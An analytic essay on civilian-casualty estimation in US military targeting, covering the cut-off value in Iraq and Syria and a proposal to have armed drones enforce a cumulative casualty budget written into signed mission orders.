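# Casualty thresholds and collateral-damage budgets as machine-checked limits on military missions

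## From a threshold for each strike to a budget for the whole mission

A casualty budget is a limit on the civilian harm that a military force expects to cause over a whole mission or period, and each strike uses up part of it. Suppose a commander sends eight armed drones to find and destroy rocket launchers in a river valley over two days. The drones carry a signed, machine-readable order in which the commander has fixed the area, the hours and the kind of target, and capped total estimated civilian casualties at 20. Before each attack, an onboard computer adds that attack's estimate to the running total. If the sum would exceed 20, the drone does not fire, however valuable the launcher is.

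Armed forces already estimate how many civilians a strike may kill or injure, and some have set a number above which a more senior officer or official must decide. They have mostly applied such numbers to one strike at a time. A machine-enforced limit on the running total for a whole mission would differ from the law and orders that govern single strikes.

### The proportionality rule and rules of engagement

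Proportionality is the rule of war that forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". States wrote it into Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which publishes the official text in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), counted 169 states as parties by April 2010. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and refrain from launching an attack that would break the proportionality rule. If the excess becomes apparent only later, the attack must stop. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck,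 in the ICRC's study of customary law, find that state practice has made the rule binding in civil wars as well as in wars between states.

The treaty contains no number. In April 2007 Wright, who was preparing to deploy to Iraq, asked a panel at a course for US Army lawyers whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" means. The panel included a legal planner from the Israeli military, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator on the law of war. Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was simply unreasonable.

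The rule is vague, and it also requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage for each attack. Two expected deaths may be excessive when the target is an empty lookout post and acceptable when it is a launcher about to fire on a city. A casualty budget limits civilian deaths without accounting for military advantage, so a strike within the budget can still be unlawful, and a strike that the budget blocks may have been lawful. The duty to call off an excessive attack also applies however much of the budget remains.

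A casualty budget belongs among the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons. These orders are often stricter than the law. A government may want fewer civilian deaths than the law allows, for instance because an ally objects to them, and it can set a lower limit in its orders without claiming that the law requires it.

### The casualty estimate and the cut-off value

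*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a public instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, defines the military terms precisely. A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before a strike, of harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target. The casualty estimate is the part of that forecast that gives the number of civilians and other non-combatants, such as medical staff, chaplains and prisoners, expected to be killed or injured. An analyst estimates the casualties for each building or open area that the weapon could affect, adds the figures and rounds the sum up to a whole number.

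The non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV, was the casualty estimate above which a US strike needed approval from a higher authority. Under the 2015 instruction, that authority was the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. They also set the value for each operation, and the regional commander could set it if they had not. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* cites a report on a strike in Iraq under a standard of "NCV = 0", which meant that an estimate of even one casualty would have required higher approval. The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

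A strike above the cut-off value could go ahead once the right person had approved it, so the value was never a maximum, though it is commonly misread as one. It applied to each target separately, because the instruction ties the casualty estimate to a given target and the analyst adds up casualties only for that target. It is also commonly misread as an allowance for a whole campaign. BuzzFeed News explains it as the number of casualties "a military operation" can sustain without senior approval, which a reader could easily take for a total.

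### Threshold, hard limit and budget

A threshold requires a superior to decide on any strike whose casualty estimate exceeds it. A hard limit forbids any strike with an estimate above a set number, and a superior cannot override it. A budget limits the total estimated casualties across all strikes in a mission. The table applies these three rules to ten hypothetical strikes with a casualty estimate of 4 each, and to a separate strike with an estimate of 9.

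| Rule | Test before each strike | Ten strikes estimated at 4 | One strike estimated at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 5 | Is this estimate above 5? | All ten go ahead on local authority; the total reaches 40 | A higher authority decides |
| Hard limit of 5 | Is this estimate above 5? | All ten go ahead; the total reaches 40 | No strike |
| Budget of 20 | Would the running total pass 20? | Five go ahead; no sixth strike | The strike goes ahead if at least 9 remain |

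If *e*₁, *e*₂, … are the successive estimates, the threshold and the hard limit apply to each *e*ₖ separately, while the budget applies to the sum *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ. With only the threshold in place, the estimates for the ten strikes add up to eight times the cut-off value without anyone above the local commander having to review any of the strikes.

Whether that is a defect is debatable. Each of the ten strikes destroyed something of military value, and if each was proportionate, their combined toll is not separately unlawful. A budget also restricts the sixth strike more than the first, although the launcher may be just as dangerous and the civilians near it just as few. But the people of the valley live through all ten strikes, and a commander who would accept 40 casualties there should decide that openly at some point. The threshold never requires that decision, whereas a budget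 requires the commander to make it at the start, when choosing the number.

In the last column of the table, a budget with 20 units unused allows a single strike that either of the other rules would have stopped or referred up the chain of command. An order meant to control both the worst strike and the total therefore needs a limit for each strike as well as a budget for the mission. It must also define the mission, because a commander who splits one operation into two, each with its own budget of 20, doubles the allowance.

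Designers can choose what happens when the budget reaches zero. In the version examined here, the machine stops using force, and only a person with the proper authority can issue a new order with a new budget. The decision to continue still goes up the chain of command, but only after the weapon has stopped.

### A signed order and its checker

An authorization token is a digitally signed message stating what a system may do, where, until when and within what limits. Signing relies on two very large numbers. Headquarters keeps one of them, the private key, secret, and software combines it with the exact text of the order to produce a short string of characters, the signature. The drones hold the other number, the public key, and use it to test whether the signature fits the text. Nobody can practically use the public key to work out the private key or forge a signature. If an enemy or a careless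 technician changes the 20 in the order to 200, the test fails.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this text and that nobody has altered it since. It cannot prove that the right officer held the key, that 20 was a sensible number, or that a figure is true. Suppose an analyst signs an estimate of 4 casualties for a farmhouse while 12 people are sheltering in the cellar. The signature on that estimate is still valid.

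The checker is the hardware or software that tests a proposed act against the token and permits or refuses it. In the valley it would sit between the drone's targeting program and its weapon. It would verify the signature, compare the place, time and kind of target with the order, and add the new strike's charge, which is the amount that strike takes from the budget, to the amount already used. If the sum is 20 or less, the checker permits the strike. Because the checker cannot observe the farmhouse, it relies on the estimator, the person, unit or program that produced the figure. If the estimator supplies a figure of 4 for a strike on twelve people, the checker will treat it as a strike on four.

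### How far the idea exists

No state or company appears to have publicly described a machine-readable order that contains a cumulative casualty limit, although an unpublished example could well exist. The idea is best treated as a proposal that combines existing practices. Militaries already estimate casualties and set thresholds for individual strikes. Israel's daily limit of October 2023 is a military precedent for counting casualties across strikes, but it was addressed to officers rather than machines. Civilian regulators of rockets and fisheries also set limits on harm.

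Machine-readable orders are still mostly at the design stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal instruments that machines can execute. A military planner would write a mission plan in the usual format and add programmable clauses, which would be sent to the drone before launch. If headquarters withdrew the mission's authority while the drone was out of contact, the withdrawal would take effect when the link returned. Until then, the authority would end only if the drone reached a limit in the plan. The proposal would also put rules of engagement and targeting directives into this form after a legal officer had reviewed them. Its worked example is a search-and-rescue drone in a fictional alpine exercise, so there are no casualties to count against a budget. A casualty budget would add a limit that shrinks as the mission uses it up.

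*Policy Cards* (2025) sets out another format, which covers AI agents in general and includes a card for an assistant that plans drone missions for a coalition. The card combines a hard limit, which prohibits autonomous attacks, with a referral rule, which requires the assistant to escalate target designation to a human. Neither rule involves a running total.

The case for putting limits into the order is strongest where a weapon will act out of human sight. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph from the US Army War College, finds that US policy explains how to approve the development of autonomous weapons but offers little guidance on using them. Deveraux argues that people control such weapons through the choices they make before launch, and would have staffs work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission. A casualty budget would fit on that checklist.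 It would also at most partly meet a requirement described by SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, that the people legally responsible for an autonomous weapon be able to reasonably foresee and limit its effects. The ICRC (2026), in a report on autonomous weapons, treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement, and a commander who signed a number two days earlier has not thereby assessed the farmhouse.

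A binding budget conflicts with military doctrine. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes collateral damage estimation as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that their method should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target, and that it does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. A checker that blocks a strike because a sum has reached 20 would violate the first warning. Its designers would also have to decide whether a drone may exceed the budget to protect soldiers under fire, and who may declare that they are under fire.

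### Who computes, how to charge uncertainty, and what scarcity does to estimates

The checker only adds up casualty estimates, so its reliability depends on who produces them. If the drone's own software does, the system that selects the targets also decides how much of the budget each one uses. Analysts at headquarters would be more independent, but they need time and a working communications link. Estimates also go out of date, and a figure from the morning may be wrong by the time the drone arrives. The Joint Chiefs call the estimates perishable, and their method leaves out people who are passing through unless precise data about them exist.

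A mission budget also needs a rule for how many casualties to deduct when the estimate for a strike is uncertain. Suppose a house is empty nine nights out of ten and holds 40 people on the tenth, all of whom a strike would kill or injure. The average is 4 casualties, so if analysts deduct the average, a budget of 20 allows five strikes on such houses. If the houses fill independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the five strikes hits a full house is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, and one such strike causes twice the casualties the whole budget allows. Deducting the worst case would rule out all five strikes, although most of the houses would have been empty. A threshold for each strike has the same problem, but under a budget the errors add up across strikes. Rounding adds up too. Ten strikes with raw estimates of 3.1 each total 31, but 40 if the analyst rounds each estimate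 up first. Reconciliation, which means correcting a deduction after the strike when evidence of the actual harm arrives, could fix some of this if someone collects the evidence before the next strike.

A budget also changes incentives. Under a threshold of 5, an analyst feels pressure to lower an estimate mainly when it comes out at 6 or 7. Under a budget, any reduction helps, because lowering one strike's estimate from 4 to 2 leaves two more casualties for later strikes, and the pressure grows as the balance falls. This pressure can be useful, since it gives a force with little budget left good reason to choose a smaller warhead or to wait until an office building has emptied for the night. But relabelling the people in a building as fighters, or assuming without evidence that they have left, saves just as much of the budget and takes less effort. A commander with 12 casualties left in the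 budget on the last evening may also start to regard them as already accepted by headquarters.

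## How the US military estimates civilian casualties before a strike

The drones in the river valley can count a strike against their budget only if someone supplies a casualty estimate. The US armed forces have a standard way of producing one, called the collateral damage estimation methodology. An analyst analyzes a proposed strike in up to five levels. At each of the first four, the analyst looks for a combination of weapon and method of use that keeps the risk to nearby civilians low, and stops if such a combination exists. The analyst estimates how many people the strike may kill or injure only at the fifth level.

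The fullest public account of the method is CJCSI 3160.01B, an instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in December 2015. Two editions have followed, 3160.01C and, in 2021, 3160.01D. Defense Daily describes 3160.01C as classified and reports that US Central Command used it against Islamic State targets in Iraq and Syria. Little else about either edition appears to be public, so the details here come from the 2015 edition. At least one of them, the cut-off value, is out of date.

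### The five questions and the hazard area

Before any strike, planners must answer five questions. Have they positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians and other non-combatants do they think the attack will kill or injure? Is that harm excessive relative to the military advantage, and must a higher commander decide?

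A casualty budget uses only the estimated number of civilian casualties, which depends on how the people at the target are identified. An analyst who believes that the men in a yard are a rocket crew does not count them as civilians. The estimate may then be zero even if the men are farmers, and the budget would not count their deaths. According to the Joint Chiefs, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets. Other staff are mainly responsible for identifying the target, and the analyst only confirms that they have done so.

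The analyst draws a hazard area around the target to find out who is within the weapon's reach. Its size depends on the collateral effects radius, which combines how far the warhead's effects reach with how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint. For a single vehicle, the analyst measures the radius from the aimpoint, so the hazard area is a circle. For a building or compound, the analyst measures it from the target's edge, so the hazard area is the shape of the target with a margin around it.

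The landing error has two parts: the weapon may miss the coordinates, and the coordinates may be wrong. The method expresses each part as the radius of a circle that covers 90 per cent of cases, then combines the two as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, hypothetical errors of 3 metres and 4 metres give a total of √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres. About one weapon in ten would land farther than that from the target even without a malfunction. The published radii partly allow for this, because the tables for guided weapons assume the least accurate guidance system and round the results up. A joint technical group derives the radii from weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and keeps them on a classified network.

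### Levels 1 to 4

At each level, the analyst checks whether any civilian person or place lies inside the hazard area. If none does, the analyst rates the strike "low" and ends the analysis. Otherwise, the analyst rates it "high" and moves to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapon usually gives a smaller hazard radius.

| Level | What the analyst considers | What a low rating requires of the crew |
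|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon, using one large radius | No particular restriction |
| 2 | Guided weapons as a class | A guided weapon |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead or one with a smaller radius, sometimes with a delayed fuze |
| 4 | A particular warhead and the types of building nearby | Usually a delayed fuze, so that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target |
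| 5 | The number of people whom the strike may kill or injure | The same weapon and fuze, sometimes only by day or only by night |

The radius marks the distance at which the risk falls below a set threshold. At Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10 per cent probability of a serious wound to a person standing unprotected on open ground in a summer-weight uniform. At Level 4, it is 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings from blast. The Joint Chiefs describe the Level 4 threshold as an amount of damage in one place and as a probability of damage in others, which would matter to anyone trying to convert it into a risk for each person.

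Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors, where walls give some protection from flying fragments and the main danger is that the building collapses on them. One weakness of this assumption is blast debris. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody had characterized its effects, although forces had seen in operations that it was a significant hazard. The assumption also does not hold for outdoor places such as markets and sports grounds, so if one lies inside the Level 3 hazard area, the strike has to go to Level 5.

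Some strikes go to Level 5 regardless of the distances. They include attacks on dual-use targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes, and on targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields. Attacks that could release toxic material or cause a flood also go to Level 5 if planners cannot prevent the release or flood.

A low rating is valid only with the restrictions that produced it. If an analyst rates a strike low at Level 4 for a small warhead with a delayed fuze, the rating does not cover a larger warhead or the small one set to burst in the air. A signed mission order would therefore have to list the warhead and fuze setting beside each rating, and the checker would have to compare both with what the drone is about to use, which is easier for a machine than judging a casualty estimate.

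### Level 5: the casualty calculation

Level 5 is the only level that produces a number. For each place that the weapon could affect, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The analyst calculates the affected area by multiplying the place's length, width and number of floors by the share of it inside the hazard area, estimated to the nearest 5 per cent. To estimate the number of people, the analyst uses a table of typical densities for houses, schools, restaurants, factories and other kinds of place. The table has separate columns for day, night and "episodic" events such as religious holidays.

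The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the strike is expected to kill or injure, and it is either 1.0 or 0.25. The higher value applies to people in the open and to buildings that reach into the inner half of the radius. The lower value applies to buildings that reach only the outer half. For a dual-use target, the analyst applies 1.0 to the part within the radius and treats everyone there as a civilian unless there is more specific intelligence.

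Suppose a rocket launcher stands in a yard near a workshop, an apartment house and a market square. All the inputs in this example are invented. The workshop measures 100 by 50 feet on two floors, the apartment house 80 by 50 feet on three floors, and the square 60 by 50 feet.

| Place | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night / market day) | Casualty factor | Estimate (day / night / market day) |
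|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 30% of 10,000 = 3,000 | 4 / 0.1 / 4 | 1.0 | 12 / 0.3 / 12 |
| Apartment house | 25% of 12,000 = 3,000 | 2 / 6 / 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 1.5 |
| Market square | 20% of 3,000 = 600 | 5 / 0 / 20 | 1.0 | 3 / 0 / 12 |
| Sum | | | | 16.5 / 4.8 / 25.5 |
| Casualty estimate, rounded up | | | | 17 / 5 / 26 |

Under the 2015 rules, a cut-off value of 5 would give this strike a rating of "5 Low", provided the force attacked at night. If the cut-off value were 4, all three estimates would exceed it, so the rating would be "5 High" and the decision would go to a higher authority. "Low" means something different at Level 5, where it can accompany any estimate up to the cut-off value. A checker that read only the word "low" could deduct nothing from the collateral-damage budget for a strike with an estimate of 5.

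The night estimate is sensitive to small judgements. If the analyst put the affected share of the apartment house at 30 per cent instead of 25, the sum would be 5.7, which rounds up to 6. If the building stood slightly closer, so that one corner reached into the inner half of the radius, its casualty factor would jump from 0.25 to 1.0 and the estimate for the strike would rise from 5 to 19. Analysts may also leave out any building that something else shields from the weapon. The Joint Chiefs allow them to decide this with approved software or by hand. If an analyst decided that the workshop shielded the apartment house, the night sum would fall to 0.3, which rounds up to 1.

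A budget of 20 would therefore allow four such strikes at night by the original estimate, one if the building were closer, and twenty if the analyst accepted the shielding. Two analysts can also reach different figures without either making a mistake. One may use the weakest nearby building to set a single radius, which tends to raise the estimate, while the other assesses each building separately, which takes longer and gives a more refined figure. The Joint Chiefs accept both approaches and ask only that analysts be consistent and tell the commander what they have assumed. A commander can take those assumptions into account for a single decision, but a running total doesn't preserve them, so an order that includes a budget should also specify which approach to use.

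The estimate is an average over a building, and actual casualties may be much higher or lower. At the density used in the example, 72 people sleep in the apartment house, and the estimate is 4.5 casualties. If the whole building collapsed, the number could be many times higher. It could also be lower, because the density tables use standard maximum figures for each activity, and on many nights fewer people will be home. The calculation also counts deaths and injuries together, so a budget based on it would limit only their combined total.

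The Joint Chiefs insist that Level 5 estimates must never be portrayed as "a precise 'casualty count'", but a budget treats them as counts when it subtracts them from a limit of 20. The order could address this by stating that the limit applies to estimated casualties, not actual ones. Its readers would then have to remember that a mission can stay within its limit and still kill more than 20 people.

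### Who produces the estimate

Under the 2015 method, a trained analyst makes the estimate using tables and, usually, software. To qualify, an analyst takes an accredited course and passes two examinations, one on applying the method and one on policy. The analyst's unit then certifies that he or she can use the local tools and has made accurate estimates under supervision. A unit that supports a regional command also teaches the rules for that theatre. Anyone who has not done the work for twelve months must be recertified. The Joint Staff's 2009 briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* sets out a 40-hour course, with four hours on the casualty calculation and eight on practical exercises.

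Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population tables for countries and regions. The regional commands set the priorities and may use several tables for one country. In the instruction's first edition, in 2009, the Joint Chiefs required those commands to develop the population data themselves, with help from the intelligence agencies. Where commanders on the ground have better information about a particular building, analysts use that instead of the table. So the valley's figures might mix a national average for farmhouses with a patrol's count of the people in one of them, and the two are not equally reliable.

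Analysts can use software for some of the arithmetic and drawing, or do everything by hand. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs listed two authorized programs, and the technical group that publishes the radii also approves the tools. Defense Daily has reported a dispute over whether the Pentagon can practically measure how accurate its tools are. A commander can therefore infer from a program's approval that it applies the method properly, but can infer much less about how often its estimates are correct.

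Analysts also have to decide who counts as a civilian. The estimate leaves out people who voluntarily place themselves in front of a target to protect it, because the 2015 rules treat them as taking part in the fighting. It includes people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there and people whose status is unknown. Twenty people on a roof can therefore add 20 to the estimate or nothing, depending on why an analyst concludes they are there. French doctrine also leaves out voluntary shields, but under CICDE's *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), a crowd that gathers to discourage an attack without blocking the enemy's forces remains protected.

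A forward observer, an air controller on the ground or the aircrew can make a "field" estimate, typically by voice, when there is no time for a formal analysis. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that carries more risk. They want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain, and field estimators typically may not use Level 4.

The drones' own software would work in similar conditions, with little time and perhaps no link to an analyst. The 2015 rules have no category for a program that estimates casualties on its own. To stay close to those rules, certified analysts could estimate the casualties at known launcher sites before take-off and sign the results. A launcher that appeared anywhere else would require a call to headquarters, and the drone would have to hold its fire if nobody answered.

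### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs list several things that the method does not cover:

- weapons that malfunction, unknown delivery errors, and crews who change tactics at the last moment
- people and vehicles passing through, whose presence analysts cannot predict with reasonable certainty
- secondary explosions, for instance when a strike sets off stored ammunition or fuel
- tank guns, machine guns and many other direct-fire weapons, including most guns and unguided rockets on aircraft
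- cluster munitions and some long-range unguided artillery at Level 4 and above
- nuclear weapons and cyber operations.

Commanders do not need a formal estimate for direct-fire weapons because the danger comes from where the rounds scatter rather than from the blast of a large warhead. They must still apply the law of war when they use these weapons.

Several of these exclusions affect the valley mission. If a strike on a rocket launcher sets off its rockets, the damage may reach houses that the analyst correctly placed outside the hazard area. A drone that attacked with a gun might need no estimate, so if the budget counted only required estimates, the drone could keep firing without using any of it. The order would have to prohibit such weapons or set how much of the budget each use takes up.

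Analysts count passers-by when they have precise data, so a collateral-damage budget creates an incentive to observe less before a strike. If a drone's camera shows a bus stopping beside the launcher, the estimate should go up. A drone with a poorer camera, or one that watched for less time, would miss the bus, and the same strike would use less of the budget. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target works against this incentive. A designer could also counter it by requiring a minimum period of observation before any strike.

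### Strikes with no number, and numbers that go out of date

Most of the method is meant to avoid Level 5, and a strike rated low at an earlier level gets no casualty estimate. A table in the Joint Staff briefing marks casualties "NO" for Levels 1 to 4 and "YES" for Level 5. A budget that relied on these figures would count no casualties for any strike whose assessment stopped at or before Level 4.

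Such a strike still carries a small risk to civilians. If ten people stood just outside a Level 3 hazard area, each with a probability of a serious wound just under 10 per cent, nearly one of them would be seriously wounded on average, yet the strike would count as zero against the budget. This is close to the worst case that the rating allows, since most civilians will be farther away. Even so, a long mission could include dozens of low-rated strikes, and each would count as zero regardless of how many came before it.

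Running the Level 5 calculation for every strike would not help, because the formula counts only people in places that the hazard area touches. A low rating at an earlier level means there are no such places, so the result would still be zero. Deducting at least 1 from the budget for every strike would record that each carries some risk, but it would end a mission with a budget of 20 after twenty strikes, even if all of them were in unpopulated areas.

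French practice suggests a more exact way to deduct strikes rated below Level 5 from a casualty budget. CICDE describes the same five levels as the US method and calls the French method fully interoperable with those of the US and NATO. The French defence staff sets the acceptable probability of killing or injuring a civilian, with 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples, and analysts hold it constant from Level 1 to Level 4 by restricting the weapons more tightly at each step. As in the US method, analysts estimate the number of casualties only at Level 5. But with a stated risk of 1 per cent, planners could deduct half a casualty for a strike at a lower level near 50 people. That would usually be too much, because 1 per cent is the limit and people farther away face less risk. Someone would also have to count the 50 people, whereas analysts at these levels look mainly at how far away the nearest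 civilians are.

The French method also ties each level to a rank, so a strike at a higher level needs a more senior decision-maker even when nobody has estimated casualties. A mission order could copy this by requiring a human decision for everything above Level 3, for example, and applying the budget only to strikes with casualty estimates. Allies who share a method may use it under different rules. In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Staff, the aircraft's nationality determined which country's rules of engagement governed a strike. A coalition with one budget would first have to agree whose rules determine how much each strike counts against the budget.

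The Joint Chiefs treat an estimate based on local observation as valid only while the force keeps its identification of the target and its information about people's movements up to date. The information about buildings can be much older. Images used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander agrees and there is no sign of change, so they may not show that a family has since moved into an empty barn.

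An estimate can go out of date within hours. For these estimates, night ends at the first morning twilight unless a command has better information about local habits. Suppose an analyst signs the night estimate of 5 for the launcher in the yard at midnight, and bad weather delays the drone until after dawn. People are now arriving at the workshop, and the right estimate is 17. The checker would still accept the signed figure and subtract 5 from the budget, unless the order also included an expiry time for the estimate. An expiry time would account for the change from night to day, but not for extra people at the apartment house during a wedding.

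Moving targets are harder to assess because a launcher on the road may pass a school between the decision to fire and the impact. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to allow for the weapon's flight time and the target's speed. They also permit analysts to draw the hazard area differently, by measuring the radius outward from the houses and schools along the likely route. Any point on the road outside those areas is rated low for collateral damage from the chosen weapon. Headquarters could load such a map into the drones before launch, and a checker could compare the predicted point of impact with it without estimating how many people are at home.

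## The US casualty cut-off value in Iraq and Syria, and its removal in 2018

Until 2018, the cut-off value determined which US strikes the commander running an operation could approve. The others were rated "5 High" and went by default to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value was "a way of deciding who can approve the attack" and did not determine whether the attack could happen.

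Depending on how many casualties planners expected, the approver could be the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the Secretary or the President, according to Defense Daily. Even a low estimate did not guarantee local approval, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff let higher headquarters impose tighter rules.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran a cell of Predator drone operators in 2001, told Defense Daily how the cut-off value originated. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. A lawyer at US Central Command, the headquarters for the region, objected that nobody could identify the four people around him. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away. Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. With a value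 of 6, for example, a commander could strike a target with 4 civilians nearby, and the lawyers would have to stand down. This is one participant's recollection two decades later, and he thinks the value was a mistake. If he is right about its origin, commanders wanted the number partly because it gave them permission to strike.

### The values from 2003 to 2016

The Pentagon traditionally classified the cut-off value, so the known figures come from leaks, retired officers and anonymous officials. Military Times (2016), which spoke to six Defense Department officials about the campaign against Islamic State, gives the most detailed account from the time.

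| War and period | Reported value | Where it applied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | The invasion | Defense Daily |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 | Some targets during the troop surge | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | The troop surge | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, during the surge | As low as 1 | Not stated | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State campaign, until late 2016 | 0 | Most targets | Defense Daily |
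| Islamic State campaign, from late 2015 | Up to 10, sometimes more | Particular areas, including parts of Ramadi | Military Times |
| Islamic State campaign, 2015–16 | 15 | Single operations, on request | Defense Daily |

These sources rarely identify who chose a figure. Usually, according to BuzzFeed News, the military worked out a number, the President and the Secretary of Defense approved it, and it went into the rules of engagement. The two figures for Afghanistan may both be right, since values could differ between forces in the same war and between individual operations. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

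The 2003 value is the best documented. The World Socialist Web Site (2003), which opposed the war, reported on a July 2003 briefing by the US air commander, Moseley. Aircraft had carried out more than 20,000 strikes in three weeks. Any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the personal approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense. He received more than 50 such requests, roughly one for every 400 strikes, and approved them all. If aircraft flew every approved strike, the estimated deaths from those strikes alone totaled more than 1,500, and the threshold did not require anyone to consider that total.

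Accounts differ on where the threshold fell. Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing* quotes Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's former chief of high-value targeting, as saying that up to 29 deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", but that at 30 planners had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush. In the other accounts, and under the 2015 instruction, an estimate equal to the value stayed with the local commander. An automated check, unlike a general, needs the test defined as either "more than 30" or "30 or more". A Common Dreams opinion piece (2009) puts the threshold at 50, perhaps by confusing it with the number of requests. The piece also reproduces a question about whether the policy still applied in Afghanistan, with the published answer given only as "DELETED".

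Human Rights Watch, in an extract included in an ICRC casebook, attributed many of the air war's civilian casualties to attacks on senior Iraqi leaders, the kind of target Garlasco was describing. It also faulted planners for not effectively assessing the risk to civilians before the attacks or the results afterwards. A threshold of 30 could do little to limit civilian casualties if the estimates checked against it were poor.

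### The loosening against Islamic State

President Obama said in May 2013 that the United States would strike terrorists only with "near-certainty" that no civilian would be killed or injured. *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014) reported that when the bombing of Islamic State began in 2014, the White House said this standard did not cover Iraq and Syria. The cut-off value for most targets there was still zero, which meant that any strike with an expected casualty was referred to someone more senior, whereas the near-certainty standard would have ruled it out. Commanders were at first more cautious than the cut-off required. A retired officer told Military Times that they had located seven Islamic State headquarters buildings in Raqqa soon after the bombing reached Syria, but had ruled them out because civilians were too close.

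From the autumn of 2015, the Pentagon let Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, who commanded the campaign, approve riskier strikes that had previously needed Central Command's approval. The officials who spoke to Military Times described a sliding scale, with a cut-off value of up to 10 in several areas and 10 or more in parts of Ramadi. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours. The value depended on the target's importance and location, and it could be higher if the strike would stop fighters from doing greater harm. The riskiest missions still needed White House approval.

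Officials were also imprecise about what the value meant. In the Military Times account, a value of 10 sometimes means the limit for an area and sometimes the number of deaths that an attack there would probably cause. BuzzFeed News reports that in 2015 an intelligence official asked a special operations soldier how many civilians would rule out a strike. The soldier replied that under 10, "we're good to take the shot".

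Officers could also raise the value for one operation by telephone. Gersten, who was MacFarland's deputy for operations and intelligence, described waking General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for an immediate increase to 15. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100", Gersten said, and told him to do what he thought best. When there was time, the discussion could take hours. Rumsfeld had also approved every request. Neither account includes a case of a superior refusing, but that doesn't prove the referral was a formality, since officers may have asked only when they expected a yes, and the accounts leave out strikes they gave up without asking.

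In December 2016, a further change let MacFarland's successor, Lieutenant General Townsend, delegate some approvals to lower commands. The Cipher Brief quotes Townsend's spokesman as saying that the aim was to support Iraqi forces faster and that the change removed no protections for civilians. A partly declassified review of data from 2015 to 2017, also described by The Cipher Brief, found temporary increases in confirmed civilian casualties but concluded that delegation was not a major cause. That finding concerns who approved the strikes, so it does not show whether a higher cut-off value led to more deaths.

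Nobody could have answered that question from the official casualty figures at the time. By April 2016, the coalition had dropped more than 40,000 bombs and the US military had acknowledged 26 civilians killed or wounded. Three strikes with estimates of 10 civilian casualties each would together have exceeded that total. A senior official told Military Times that the true number was almost certainly higher.

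### Control, or an allowance

A cut-off value gives political leaders some control over risks they can't review strike by strike. It also gives commanders in one campaign a common standard. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Joint Chiefs on human rights, told Defense Daily that without such a number there was no "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about what harm was acceptable. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, argued that the number matters most in an air war because the people ordering strikes are far from those underneath. He said there was strong evidence that lower values led to less harm. The effect of a lower value is hard to separate from other causes, since a government that sets one usually orders other precautions too.

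The soldier's remark about "under 10" illustrates the opposite risk, that an officer who hears a number often enough may stop asking whether a particular target justifies 9 deaths. Some critics went further and called the value itself a war crime. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, a legal study of the campaign against Islamic State, rejects that charge because the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires a guilty state of mind. Setting a threshold for approval does not by itself show that a commander intended an unlawful attack.

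Graham still requires commanders and targeting staff to apply the value neither "presumptively nor conclusively", and to keep their proportionality assessments focused on sparing civilians. If the value is 5, an officer who treats an estimate of 4 as lawful unless someone objects is applying it presumptively, and one who treats the comparison as settling the matter is applying it conclusively. The distinction is sound, but it depends on what the officer is thinking, and a low estimate is not referred to a superior who could check.

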